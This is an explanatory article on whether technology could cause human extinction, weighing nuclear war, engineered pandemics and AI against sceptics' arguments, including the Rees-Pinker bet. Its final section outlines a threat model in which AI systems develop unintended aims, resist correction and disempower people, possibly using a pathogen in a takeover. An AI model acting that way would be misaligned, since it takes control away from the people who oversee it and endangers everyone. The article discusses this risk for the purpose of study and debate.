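# Human extinction from technology: present concern or overstated risk, and what researchers think

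## The question and the terms it turns on

Human extinction from technology is the possibility that something people have invented ends the human species. The candidates that researchers discuss most are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people are. These differ from natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. Physicists have warned of such technological risks since at least the 1950s, and philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have since joined them. Some researchers think the danger is large enough to call for action now, while others think the warnings overstate it and draw effort away from problems whose size people can measure.

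The two camps often talk past each other, partly because disasters of very different sizes go under similar names.

### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

An extinction-level risk is a hazard that could kill everyone, or so many people that the species does not recover. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that falls short of that. Forecasting studies often define it as one that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that threshold is about 800 million deaths, which would leave more than seven billion survivors.

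Existential risk is a wider class than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, sorted risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by their scope (how many people a disaster hits) and their intensity (how badly it hits each of them). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is terminal for a whole people. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster can therefore be existential even if nobody dies, for instance if AI systems took control for good and people lived on without any say in their future. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

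Not everyone keeps to this definition. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), points out that many writers use "existential risk" to mean simply the extinction of the species. *Existential risk*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of this debate, quotes a note in which Bostrom's former institute at Oxford explains that "humanity" in the definition does not mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*.

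Loose use of these terms leads to estimates being misreported, and the best-known example comes from the astronomer Martin Rees. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave "our present civilisation on earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100, as quoted by Tickell (2003) in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. That estimate is for the collapse of a civilisation, which could leave a great many people alive. Yet the book's subtitle, as Tickell gives it, was *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and he suspected the publishers of wanting to frighten readers. About fifteen years later the magazine Undark, introducing an interview with Rees, wrote that he had given humanity only a marginal chance of surviving the century. Some other summaries call the figure a 50% probability of extinction. In the interview itself, Undark's *On Humanity's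 Tenuous Future*, Rees said it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", though he expected major setbacks to civilisation. He may have become less worried since 2003.

### How the debate began

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement in London that Albert Einstein had signed before his death that spring. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a new hydrogen bomb could be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and that nobody knew how far its fallout would drift. It said the world might recover within a few centuries if London, New York and Moscow lost all their people, but a war with many hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". It also said that none of the experts would call the worst results certain. Eleven people signed, and according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign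 your excellent statement* all but two of them were Nobel laureates. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957.

Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to newer technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) could, unlike bombs, copy themselves, so an engineered germ or machine could multiply after a single release. He thought that making one would take knowledge rather than rare uranium or a large plant, so a small group could do it. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous, much as the United States had given up biological weapons.

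The replies came quickly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, thought nobody could prevent these developments. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that people cannot say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, and that Joy was asking them to make such judgments in advance. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid made the fullest early sceptical case in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They agreed that the new technologies posed a profound challenge but faulted Joy for leaving out the courts, markets, regulators and protesters that shape what becomes of an invention.

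Bostrom's 2002 paper made existential risk a field of study. It ranked the ways intelligent life might end, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus further down. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and he called this his subjective opinion. Rees's book came out the next year.

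Many people now know the argument in the form the philosopher Toby Ord later gave it in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and that the risk will keep rising as long as the gap widens. He estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, a figure AlterNet used in the title of *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of...* (2020). This figure, too, is easy to misquote, because it covers other ways humanity could lose its long-term potential as well as extinction, which Ord treats as only the most obvious.

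On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, together with other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gives no probability or date, which probably helped it attract so many signatories but also means that a signature reveals little about how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

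### What "present concern" and "overstated" can mean

Someone who calls extinction a present concern may mean that it could happen soon. Russell and Einstein gave this kind of warning when they wrote that their readers, and the people those readers loved, were in "imminent danger".

Others mean only that preparation must start now, however far off the danger is. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". If a safeguard takes thirty years to build and the danger is forty years away, work has to begin within ten years.

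The most demanding claim is that the risk deserves priority over other problems. In a 2013 article, Bostrom argued that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so cutting that chance to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. The figure is far larger if, like Bostrom, one also counts the generations that would never be born. The 2023 statement is less demanding, since it places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, not above them.

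The charge that the risk is overstated is just as ambiguous. It can mean that disaster is less likely than the warnings suggest. Tickell took this view against Rees because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. It can mean that the disaster would be less severe, a global catastrophe with survivors who rebuild. It can mean that nobody can measure the risk. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, made this complaint and found the 50:50 figure eye-catching but largely a guess. Or it can mean that the risk is real but should rank below other problems.

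Not all of these positions conflict. The complaint about measurement only slightly weakens the case for preparation, because people sensibly insure against losses whose odds they cannot work out. It weakens the case for priority much more, because that case depends on multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. The "less severe" position also badly weakens the case for priority, since much of the value at stake lies in future generations, and survivors could still have descendants. A crude poll could count Rees on both sides, because he thinks human extinction most unlikely but has spent two decades urging governments to take the dangers of new technology seriously.

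### The two arguments

The case for concern has four premises:

1. Technology has raised the risk of extinction above its natural level.
2. At least one technology, existing or foreseeable, could kill everyone.
3. The probability that this happens within the century is not negligible.
4. Safeguards take years to build, and there is no second attempt.

If all four premises hold, preparation should start now. They do not show that the disaster is near, and giving extinction priority over malaria or poverty requires a further premise about how to weigh small chances of enormous losses.

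The case that the risk is overstated also has four:

1. The record does not support forecasts of doom.
2. Killing everyone is far harder than killing many.
3. The published probabilities are guesses.
4. Attention and restrictions have costs, and ordinary safety work does most of what is needed.

The case for concern holds only if all of its premises are true, whereas the sceptic's premises are separate objections, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

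The opening premises rely on different evidence from the past. Bostrom argues that natural hazards are unlikely to kill off humanity in the next century or two because they have failed to do so in hundreds of thousands of years, whereas humanity has no such record of surviving its own inventions. He cautions that this long survival may prove less than it seems to, because people could never have observed their own extinction. Sceptics look instead at the record of the forecasters. Tickell expected readers to remember all the predicted apocalypses that never happened, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has since documented long-run gains in health, life expectancy and literacy. Brown and Duguid recall that in 1974 experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. That forecast was too optimistic, though,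 and if technological forecasts are generally poor, reassuring ones are suspect too.

The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests about whether any technology could kill everyone. Bostrom excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan from the existential risks, and he left open whether an all-out war between the United States and Russia would end the species. He argued that if nobody can rule out extinction, the risk exists for anyone who has to decide today. A sceptic can answer that this standard would count almost anything as a risk, and Bostrom's own list included the chance that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

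The numbers for the third premise are hard to compare because they measure at least three different things. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30% for human extinction. Bostrom's 25% is for existential disaster and has no deadline, Ord's 1 in 6 is for existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and Rees's 50-50 is for civilisation surviving to 2100. Bostrom argued that even if readers distrusted his figure, a probability of about 1% would still merit very serious attention.

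The last two premises concern what to do. People usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, studying what went wrong and then changing the rules. Bostrom argued that this method is useless against extinction, because the first failure might leave no one to learn from it. Brown and Duguid replied that society slows a technology down before it reaches that point. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable by the late 1990s, but European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers then stopped much of the business. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up where it should not have been. Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy's gloom could do harm by making people feel helpless. The StarLink case shows that institutions can react strongly to a product people dislike. It is weaker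 evidence about a germ that spreads in weeks, because institutions would have to react before its release.

### Whether scientists worry about their own fields

A second question in this dispute is whether scientists are unconcerned about the dangers their own work creates. The founding documents disagree. Russell and Einstein reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". In 2000, Joy found that many people who knew about the dangers seemed to him "strangely silent" or told him his worries were nothing new. He attributed this partly to the "rapture of discovery" and partly to money, since publicising a danger brings no profit. "Unconcerned" has several senses, four of which matter here, and a scientist may be unconcerned in one sense but not the others.

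Researchers' views matter to both sides of the debate. If the people closest to a technology are calm about it, sceptics can cite them as the best-informed people on the subject, while those who fear the technology may see the same calm as a sign that nobody is guarding against the danger. If researchers are alarmed, those who fear the technology can cite their expertise, and sceptics have to explain why so many experts would be wrong about their own subject.

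The answer also bears on the sceptic's fourth premise. Scientists and engineers mostly do ordinary safety work themselves, so relying on it means relying on their willingness to look for trouble. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that reviews of physics experiments that might conceivably go catastrophically wrong were ad hoc and often depended on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in the experiments going ahead.

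## What the record of past disasters and false alarms shows

Both sides of the dispute draw lessons from humanity's survival so far. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used Bostrom's point that humanity has long survived natural hazards to estimate a maximum rate of extinction from those hazards.

### How survival limits the natural risk

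Suppose natural causes have the same chance of ending humanity every year, 1 in N. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − 1/N, and the chance of surviving T years is (1 − 1/N)^T, which is very close to exp(−T/N) when N is large. Nobody knows N, but we can ask which values are consistent with *Homo sapiens* having lasted at least 200,000 years.

If the yearly natural risk were 1 in 14,000, T/N would be about 14.3 and humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 6 in 10 million. At 1 in 87,000, T/N is about 2.3 and the chance is about 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore nearly certain that the yearly risk is below 1 in 14,000, and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these upper limits are about 0.7% and 0.1%. The actual natural risk may be far lower than either.

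Counting instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the ceiling at modest confidence to 1 in 870,000 a year. Other evidence is consistent with this. The higher fossil estimates put the extinction rate for a typical mammal species at roughly 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. Supervolcanoes fit less easily, because one estimate has them erupting about every 17,000 years. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

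None of this covers nuclear weapons, because the bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 of the past 200,000 years. With T = 81, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 1 in 35 a year, at modest confidence. At that rate humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century, far above Ord's 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes together. Surviving for 81 years is therefore compatible with almost every view in the debate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think technological risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they admit this judgement relies far more on speculation.

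### Pinker's case for taking comfort from the past

The best-known sceptical argument from this record is in the chapter on existential threats in Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, Pinker recalls decades of dread about overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, and more recent fears of runaway nanobots and robots, yet civilisation has survived. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with Rees, he argues that people regard pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as complacent and naive. If that is right, many people would predict disaster whether or not it was likely, and the number of warnings would be poor evidence of the size of the danger.

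*We're told to fear robots*, a book extract in Popular Science, describes people around the world living longer on average, catching fewer diseases and becoming less likely to die in a war, a murder or an accident. These gains came as technology grew more powerful. Technology also strengthens our defences. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, while there was still no AIDS vaccine after 40 years.

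Pinker credits much of this to the way engineers work. They build in stages, test products before release and keep improving their safety afterwards. He finds it odd to imagine that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, quotes his advice, "don't build one", about a computer designed to bring about doomsday.

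Pinker argues that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Complicated plots also tend to fail through mishaps, defections and surveillance. The history of bioterrorism gives him some support. An American religious cult made 751 people ill in 1984 without killing anyone, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. He also says that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened before.

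Together, these points mean that anyone who is alarmed has to explain why the next technology will break a pattern that so many earlier ones followed.

### Replies from other hazards and from near misses

The simplest reply is that the failed predictions were about other hazards. A mistaken forecast of famine is a reason to doubt the people who made it, and perhaps forecasters in general, but it is very little evidence of what an engineered virus could do. Some predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Pinker's example of a false alarm is the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers misread the year 2000 and bring down civilisation. Programmers spent years correcting the faulty code beforehand, and it is hard to say how much would have broken if they had not.

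*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* makes a similar point against Pinker's advice, "don't build one", since people who worry about AI mostly fear a dangerous system that its makers did not intend or foresee. Pinker's faith in testing answers this concern better than that advice does. But testing works well when a failure is small enough to learn from, and the two sides disagree about whether AI failures will stay that small.

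The philosopher Émile Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* accuses Pinker of taking at least two quotations completely out of context and of arguing against straw men, especially on AI. Torres also disputes Pinker's complaint that writers on risk ignore the psychological effects of a constant "drumbeat of doom", and cites their own writing on the value of the future as a reason for hope. Pinker's reply, published in the blog post *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), treats most of the alleged errors as quarrels over quotations and the dispute about AI as a difference of opinion. Even if Torres is right about the quotations, the figures on health and violence still hold.

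The more serious problem is that those figures can miss rare catastrophes. Pinker mentions two retorts from pessimists. One compares humanity to a man who falls off a roof and says "So far so good" as he passes each floor, and the other to someone playing Russian roulette. Rees argues that progress accumulates slowly but a loss can come all at once, as in financial markets, and that rare extreme events account for most of the total risk. If a hazard killed a billion people once every 200 years on average, it would cause five million deaths a year in the long run, more than most wars, yet there would be a 78% chance that any given 50 years would pass without a single death from it. Someone studying those 50 years would see only the improvement. Pinker accepts that wars and pandemics follow distributions with a "thick tail", in which catastrophes are unlikely but not astronomically so, but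 he disagrees with Rees about how thick the tail is.

Near misses are one source of evidence about disasters that have not happened. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, the chance of avoiding war was at most two in three, so the peaceful outcome offers little reassurance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take his lower figure and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction by nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. That gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the highest of their upper bounds on the yearly risk from natural causes.

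The result is less reliable than it looks because Kennedy's odds were one man's impression, the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and the calculation uses the worst year. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year since 1945, the average would be about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below both ceilings based on 200,000 years of survival, though still above the 1 in 870,000 based on the whole genus. A sceptic can add that the leaders stepped back in 1962. Near misses should raise one's estimate of how often crises arise, but slightly lower one's estimate of how often a crisis ends in war. A handful of crises without a war is not good evidence that crises rarely end in war, though a hundred would be.

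### The anthropic shadow

Every prediction of human extinction that anyone has been able to check has necessarily proved false, because a correct one would leave nobody to check it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom developed this idea in a 2010 article in *Risk Analysis*, under the name "anthropic shadow". The shadow consists of all the histories that nobody could find in their own past because those histories left no observers. If the shadow hides the worst outcomes, estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record will be too low.

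The idea of an anthropic shadow has drawn objections for years, and the reading list in the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* includes several. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that there are histories nobody could observe but denies that they bias the record.

A simple count shows how that could be so. Imagine 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, where each dangerous planet has a 90% chance of destroying itself within a century of inventing nuclear weapons. After the century, all the safe planets and about 100 of the dangerous ones are still inhabited. Every survivor sees a clean record, as in the shadow argument. But survivors on safe planets outnumber the others ten to one, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet this is should think it is very probably safe. Philosophers have an old example that makes the same point. A prisoner who survives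 a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can change the example so that either all the planets are safe or all are dangerous, and nobody knows which. Some people will survive either way, and all of them will have clean records. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether being alive is then evidence that the planets are safe, since more people survive if they are. Someone who thinks it isn't can keep a version of the shadow, but the firing squad example suggests that it is.

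Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much survivorship bias could distort estimates of extinction risk from natural hazards. Humans needed time to develop language and science before they could study their own past, so perhaps only a lucky species with a long history can make such estimates. The researchers modelled this delay in four ways. If the ability to do science arrives by chance in a single step at a constant rate, their upper limits on the extinction rate shift by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. This is because the few species that develop science on a very dangerous planet must have done so unusually fast, so they would look back on a history much shorter than 200,000 years. The bias becomes severe only if early development is practically impossible, for example if science always takes a fixed 200,000 years. The researchers find that implausible, partly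 because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread across Europe and western Asia.

The argument about the anthropic shadow makes little difference for nuclear weapons. If Thomas is right, people can take the 81 years since 1945 at face value, but that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 1 in 35. If he is wrong, it rules out even less. The shadow also applies mainly to extinction itself. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people alive to observe it, so the absence of one since 1945 is fairly good evidence that such disasters do not happen every few decades.

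### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees and Pinker bet $400 on whether a smaller disaster would happen, with the winnings going to charity. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, Rees predicted that a single act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack, and casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose the bet, which Pinker accepted in 2017.

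By late April 2020, when Ostertag, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, put the COVID-19 death toll at 211,533, it was becoming clear that the result of the bet between Rees and Pinker might depend on where the virus came from. The terms excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have taken the bet without that exclusion. He would win if the virus had jumped from animals to people, and Rees would win if it had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory in the city where the first cases appeared. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, but both men thought the matter too uncertain and agreed to wait.

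Rees and Pinker settled on a rule for their bet in 2022. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks Rees deserved to win, the bet would go to Rees if two public health agencies from a list of 11 had called a laboratory origin for Covid-19 more likely than not by the end of 2024. In *Wuhan wager*, Ridley complained that the rule measured bureaucratic silence. Most of the agencies had taken no position, one was China's own and another had ceased to exist. The two men used a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which closed with the answer "No", so Pinker won.

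Neither man thought this settled the scientific question. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker was about to win the bet, but he told Ridley that he put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6, which meant that by his own estimate he probably deserved to lose. Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a lab leak. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, whereas a scientist should keep weighing evidence.

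Specialists lean towards a natural origin for COVID-19. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that more than 50 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, put the probability of a natural origin at 74%. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) found virologists much less divided than American intelligence agencies, and cited studies in which the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. The CIA moved towards a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency changed its assessment after reanalysing existing intelligence and still considered both explanations plausible.

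An advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) spent more than three years investigating the origin of COVID-19. It judged an animal origin the best supported explanation, but WHO (2025) acknowledged that the group never received much of the information it needed. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members have since written in Nature that there can be no certainty without more data (reproduced in part in University of Nebraska Medical Center, *COVID's origins*). An animal origin looks more likely on the published evidence, but a laboratory accident remains possible.

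The bet is a poor test of who is right about extinction. A million casualties is about one person in 8,000, and COVID-19 killed far more than a million people without coming close to ending the species. A single outcome is also weak evidence about probabilities, since someone who gives an event a 30% chance should expect it not to happen. But the dispute shows a weakness in arguments from base rates, or how often something has happened before, because the past count can itself be uncertain. Smaller laboratory escapes have occurred. Anthrax from a Soviet weapons facility killed at least 66 people in 1979, and a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock in 2007. The number of laboratory disasters on the scale Rees described is either zero or one, depending on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, which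 remains unknown.

### How much a clean record should change anyone's mind

Suppose one person thinks the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is 1 in 100 and another thinks it is 1 in 10,000. Humanity's chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 was about 44% on the first view and 99% on the second. An onlooker who began with equal confidence in both should now favour the second by about 69 to 31. Survival so far is therefore modest evidence for the lower estimate, and the higher one remains plausible. If people had lived with nuclear weapons for 2,000 years, the higher estimate would be almost ruled out.

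Even this modest shift assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for weapons that governments keep changing. There are no years of exposure to count for an engineered pathogen that nobody has made yet, or for an AI system far more capable than any so far. Pinker's trends still give some reason to expect that people will handle new technologies competently. If they don't, the harm would depend on what such a pathogen or AI system could physically do.

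## Whether a technology could kill everyone

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. If he is right, a disaster would have to leave fewer than about one person in two million alive to cause extinction. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a disaster would also kill the likeliest survivors, such as people on remote islands, people with stores of food, and people who see the danger coming and hide.

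Survivors might also fail to rebuild, and die out later. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) consider a permanent collapse of civilisation possible but extremely improbable.

### Nuclear war

For a nuclear war to cause human extinction, it would have to escalate until it set a great many cities on fire. Smoke from the fires would have to rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Food would then have to run out everywhere, including in countries that no missile had hit, with no one able to find another source.

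The explosions and fallout from a nuclear war would come well short of killing everyone. Vermeer's team at RAND considered a war in which all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads go off. They concluded that people are too numerous and too spread out for the bombs to hit them all, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even bombs aimed at the places with the most to burn would put up less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, but far less smoke than that could still starve billions of people.

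Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled such a famine in *Nature Food* in 2022 and estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan. A war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere could kill more than five billion. Even that would leave over a billion people alive, and Australia and New Zealand fared much better than most countries in the model.

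Other researchers think the cooling would be milder. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the planet much. The amount of cooling depends on how much there is to burn in a modern city and on whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, which nobody can test at full scale. The two groups disagree about how many people would die, but neither group's results point to extinction.

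People would also look for food that doesn't depend on sunlight. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a post from the biosecurity team at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, cites a colleague's report on attacks against agriculture. According to the report, people could already make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions alive if every crop vanished at once. That figure doesn't apply directly to a nuclear war, which would wreck some of the necessary factories and pipelines, but countries far from the fighting would still have some of theirs.

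The weakest step in the argument is therefore the last, from a famine that kills billions to one that kills everybody. But this depends on the size of today's arsenals, which governments can change. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told The Debrief that existing weapons probably could not cause human extinction, but that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would "if it really wanted to". The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times as many as now. Russell and Einstein's warning about a war with many hydrogen bombs may still be right about weapons that somebody could build, even if it was wrong about those of 1955.

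### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic would start with someone making a pathogen that does not exist in nature and releasing it or letting it escape. To cause human extinction, the disease would have to kill nearly everyone it infected and spread worldwide before people could stop it. It would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Natural diseases that kill a larger share of the people they infect tend to spread less. A germ spreads only while its host is alive and meeting other people, so one that quickly disables or kills its host has fewer chances to infect anyone else. Ebola kills about half the people it infects, and its largest outbreak killed some 11,000. COVID-19 kills a far smaller share and has killed millions. The trade-off doesn't always hold, though. Without treatment, HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but it takes years to do so, which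 has allowed it to spread around the world.

Natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill. Partly for this reason, and partly because humanity has survived natural disease for so long, the Coefficient Giving post attributes more than 99% of the biological risk of extinction to technology. A designer would not face evolution's trade-offs and could in principle aim for both lethality and spread. Vermeer's team judged that people or machines could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and called pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A released pathogen would keep evolving, and milder strains might replace deadlier ones, but perhaps too slowly to save many people.

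A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive. Epidemics also tend to end before they have infected everyone. The simplest textbook model assumes that people mix evenly and, in this example, that each early case infects three others. About 6% of people, equivalent to 480 million worldwide, then never catch the disease, because infected people eventually meet too few others who can still catch it.

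Real populations mix much less evenly than that, which makes isolation the biggest obstacle to a pandemic killing everyone. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Vermeer's team also expected communities to cut themselves off once they understood that a pandemic threatened the species, so extinction would still require something to kill those communities.

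But quarantine works only if people are warned before the disease arrives. An infection that spread widely before anyone fell ill might already be on the island when the port closed. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* therefore recommends early detection of "stealth pathogens", along with better protective equipment and faster vaccine testing.

Isolation would also offer less protection against a germ that people caught from soil or dust. The Coefficient Giving post suggests that outright extinction might require a lot of such transmission, since people could otherwise survive by keeping apart, and gives mirror life as one possible case. Its author used to think that survival might then take something like spacesuits and airlocks, but now believes that existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household. It is uncertain whether enough households could get them in time.

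Attacks on crops or on the atmosphere seem less likely to cause extinction. Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, and farmers grow many different plants. If all photosynthesis stopped tomorrow, the air would still hold more than 1,000 years' worth of oxygen, according to the post.

The author has gradually come to think that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, and now attributes most of the existential risk to indirect routes. A virus might kill so many people that the survivors could not rebuild an industrial civilisation. Or an AI system might use a pathogen as part of a takeover. Isolation would then protect people less, because a capable AI system could perhaps find the villages the virus had missed.

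### Thorstad's doubts about biological risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a long series of blog posts that writers on existential risk have inflated the danger. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) discusses an interview with Ord about access to biological technology. Ord argued that as the group of people who can use it grows "thousands or millions of times larger", it becomes more likely to include one of the very rare people who would want to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

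Ord's argument applies to Pinker's point that hardly anyone has both the wish to kill on that scale and the skill to do it. Suppose one person in 100 million has the wish, and that wish and skill are unrelated. If 10,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one of them also has the wish is about 1 in 10,000, but it rises to almost 10% if ten million people have the skill. I invented these numbers to illustrate why a low rate of murderous intent is less reassuring as more people gain the ability to act on it.

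The argument gives much more reason to think that somebody might attack than that an attack would kill everyone. Wider access lets more people attempt an attack, but to kill everyone, an attack would still have to reach quarantined islands. The same spread of knowledge also gives more people access to better tests and vaccines.

Earlier in the series, Thorstad also concluded that experts widely believe the existential risk from biology this century is quite low, citing health researchers at King's College, an expert panel on biological weapons and one other group of authors. One reader who generally admires his work objected that three groups cannot show what most experts think, even if the claim is true. Another reply was that some of the doubters are talking about the next few years. People who fund work on these risks worry more about later decades, and about events they themselves consider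 improbable, so the two groups may disagree less than Thorstad suggests.

The criticism about evidence also applies to the alarmed side. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that high-stakes warnings about AI helping people make biological weapons rest on limited evidence, because no such attack has happened. Thorstad's doubts are most convincing about literal extinction, and Coefficient Giving's own specialist has moved some way towards the same view. They are less reassuring about an attack that kills a hundred million people, because the pathogen would not have to kill everyone it infected or reach the most remote islands.

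### How people could lose control of AI

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes from AI to catastrophe. People might use powerful systems as weapons, or they might lose control of them. If people use AI to make pathogens or start wars, the chain is one of those above, with an easier beginning and the same difficult end. Loss of control needs an argument of its own, and it has four steps:

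1. AI systems become more capable than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, research and persuasion.
2. The aims they pursue differ from those their developers intended.
3. A system with such aims has an incentive to resist correction.
4. It gains the means to disempower or kill people, and they cannot stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with anything like today's methods. Many researchers who worry about AI accept the four steps only as a possibility. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio and colleagues listed "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among several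 extreme risks they warned about.

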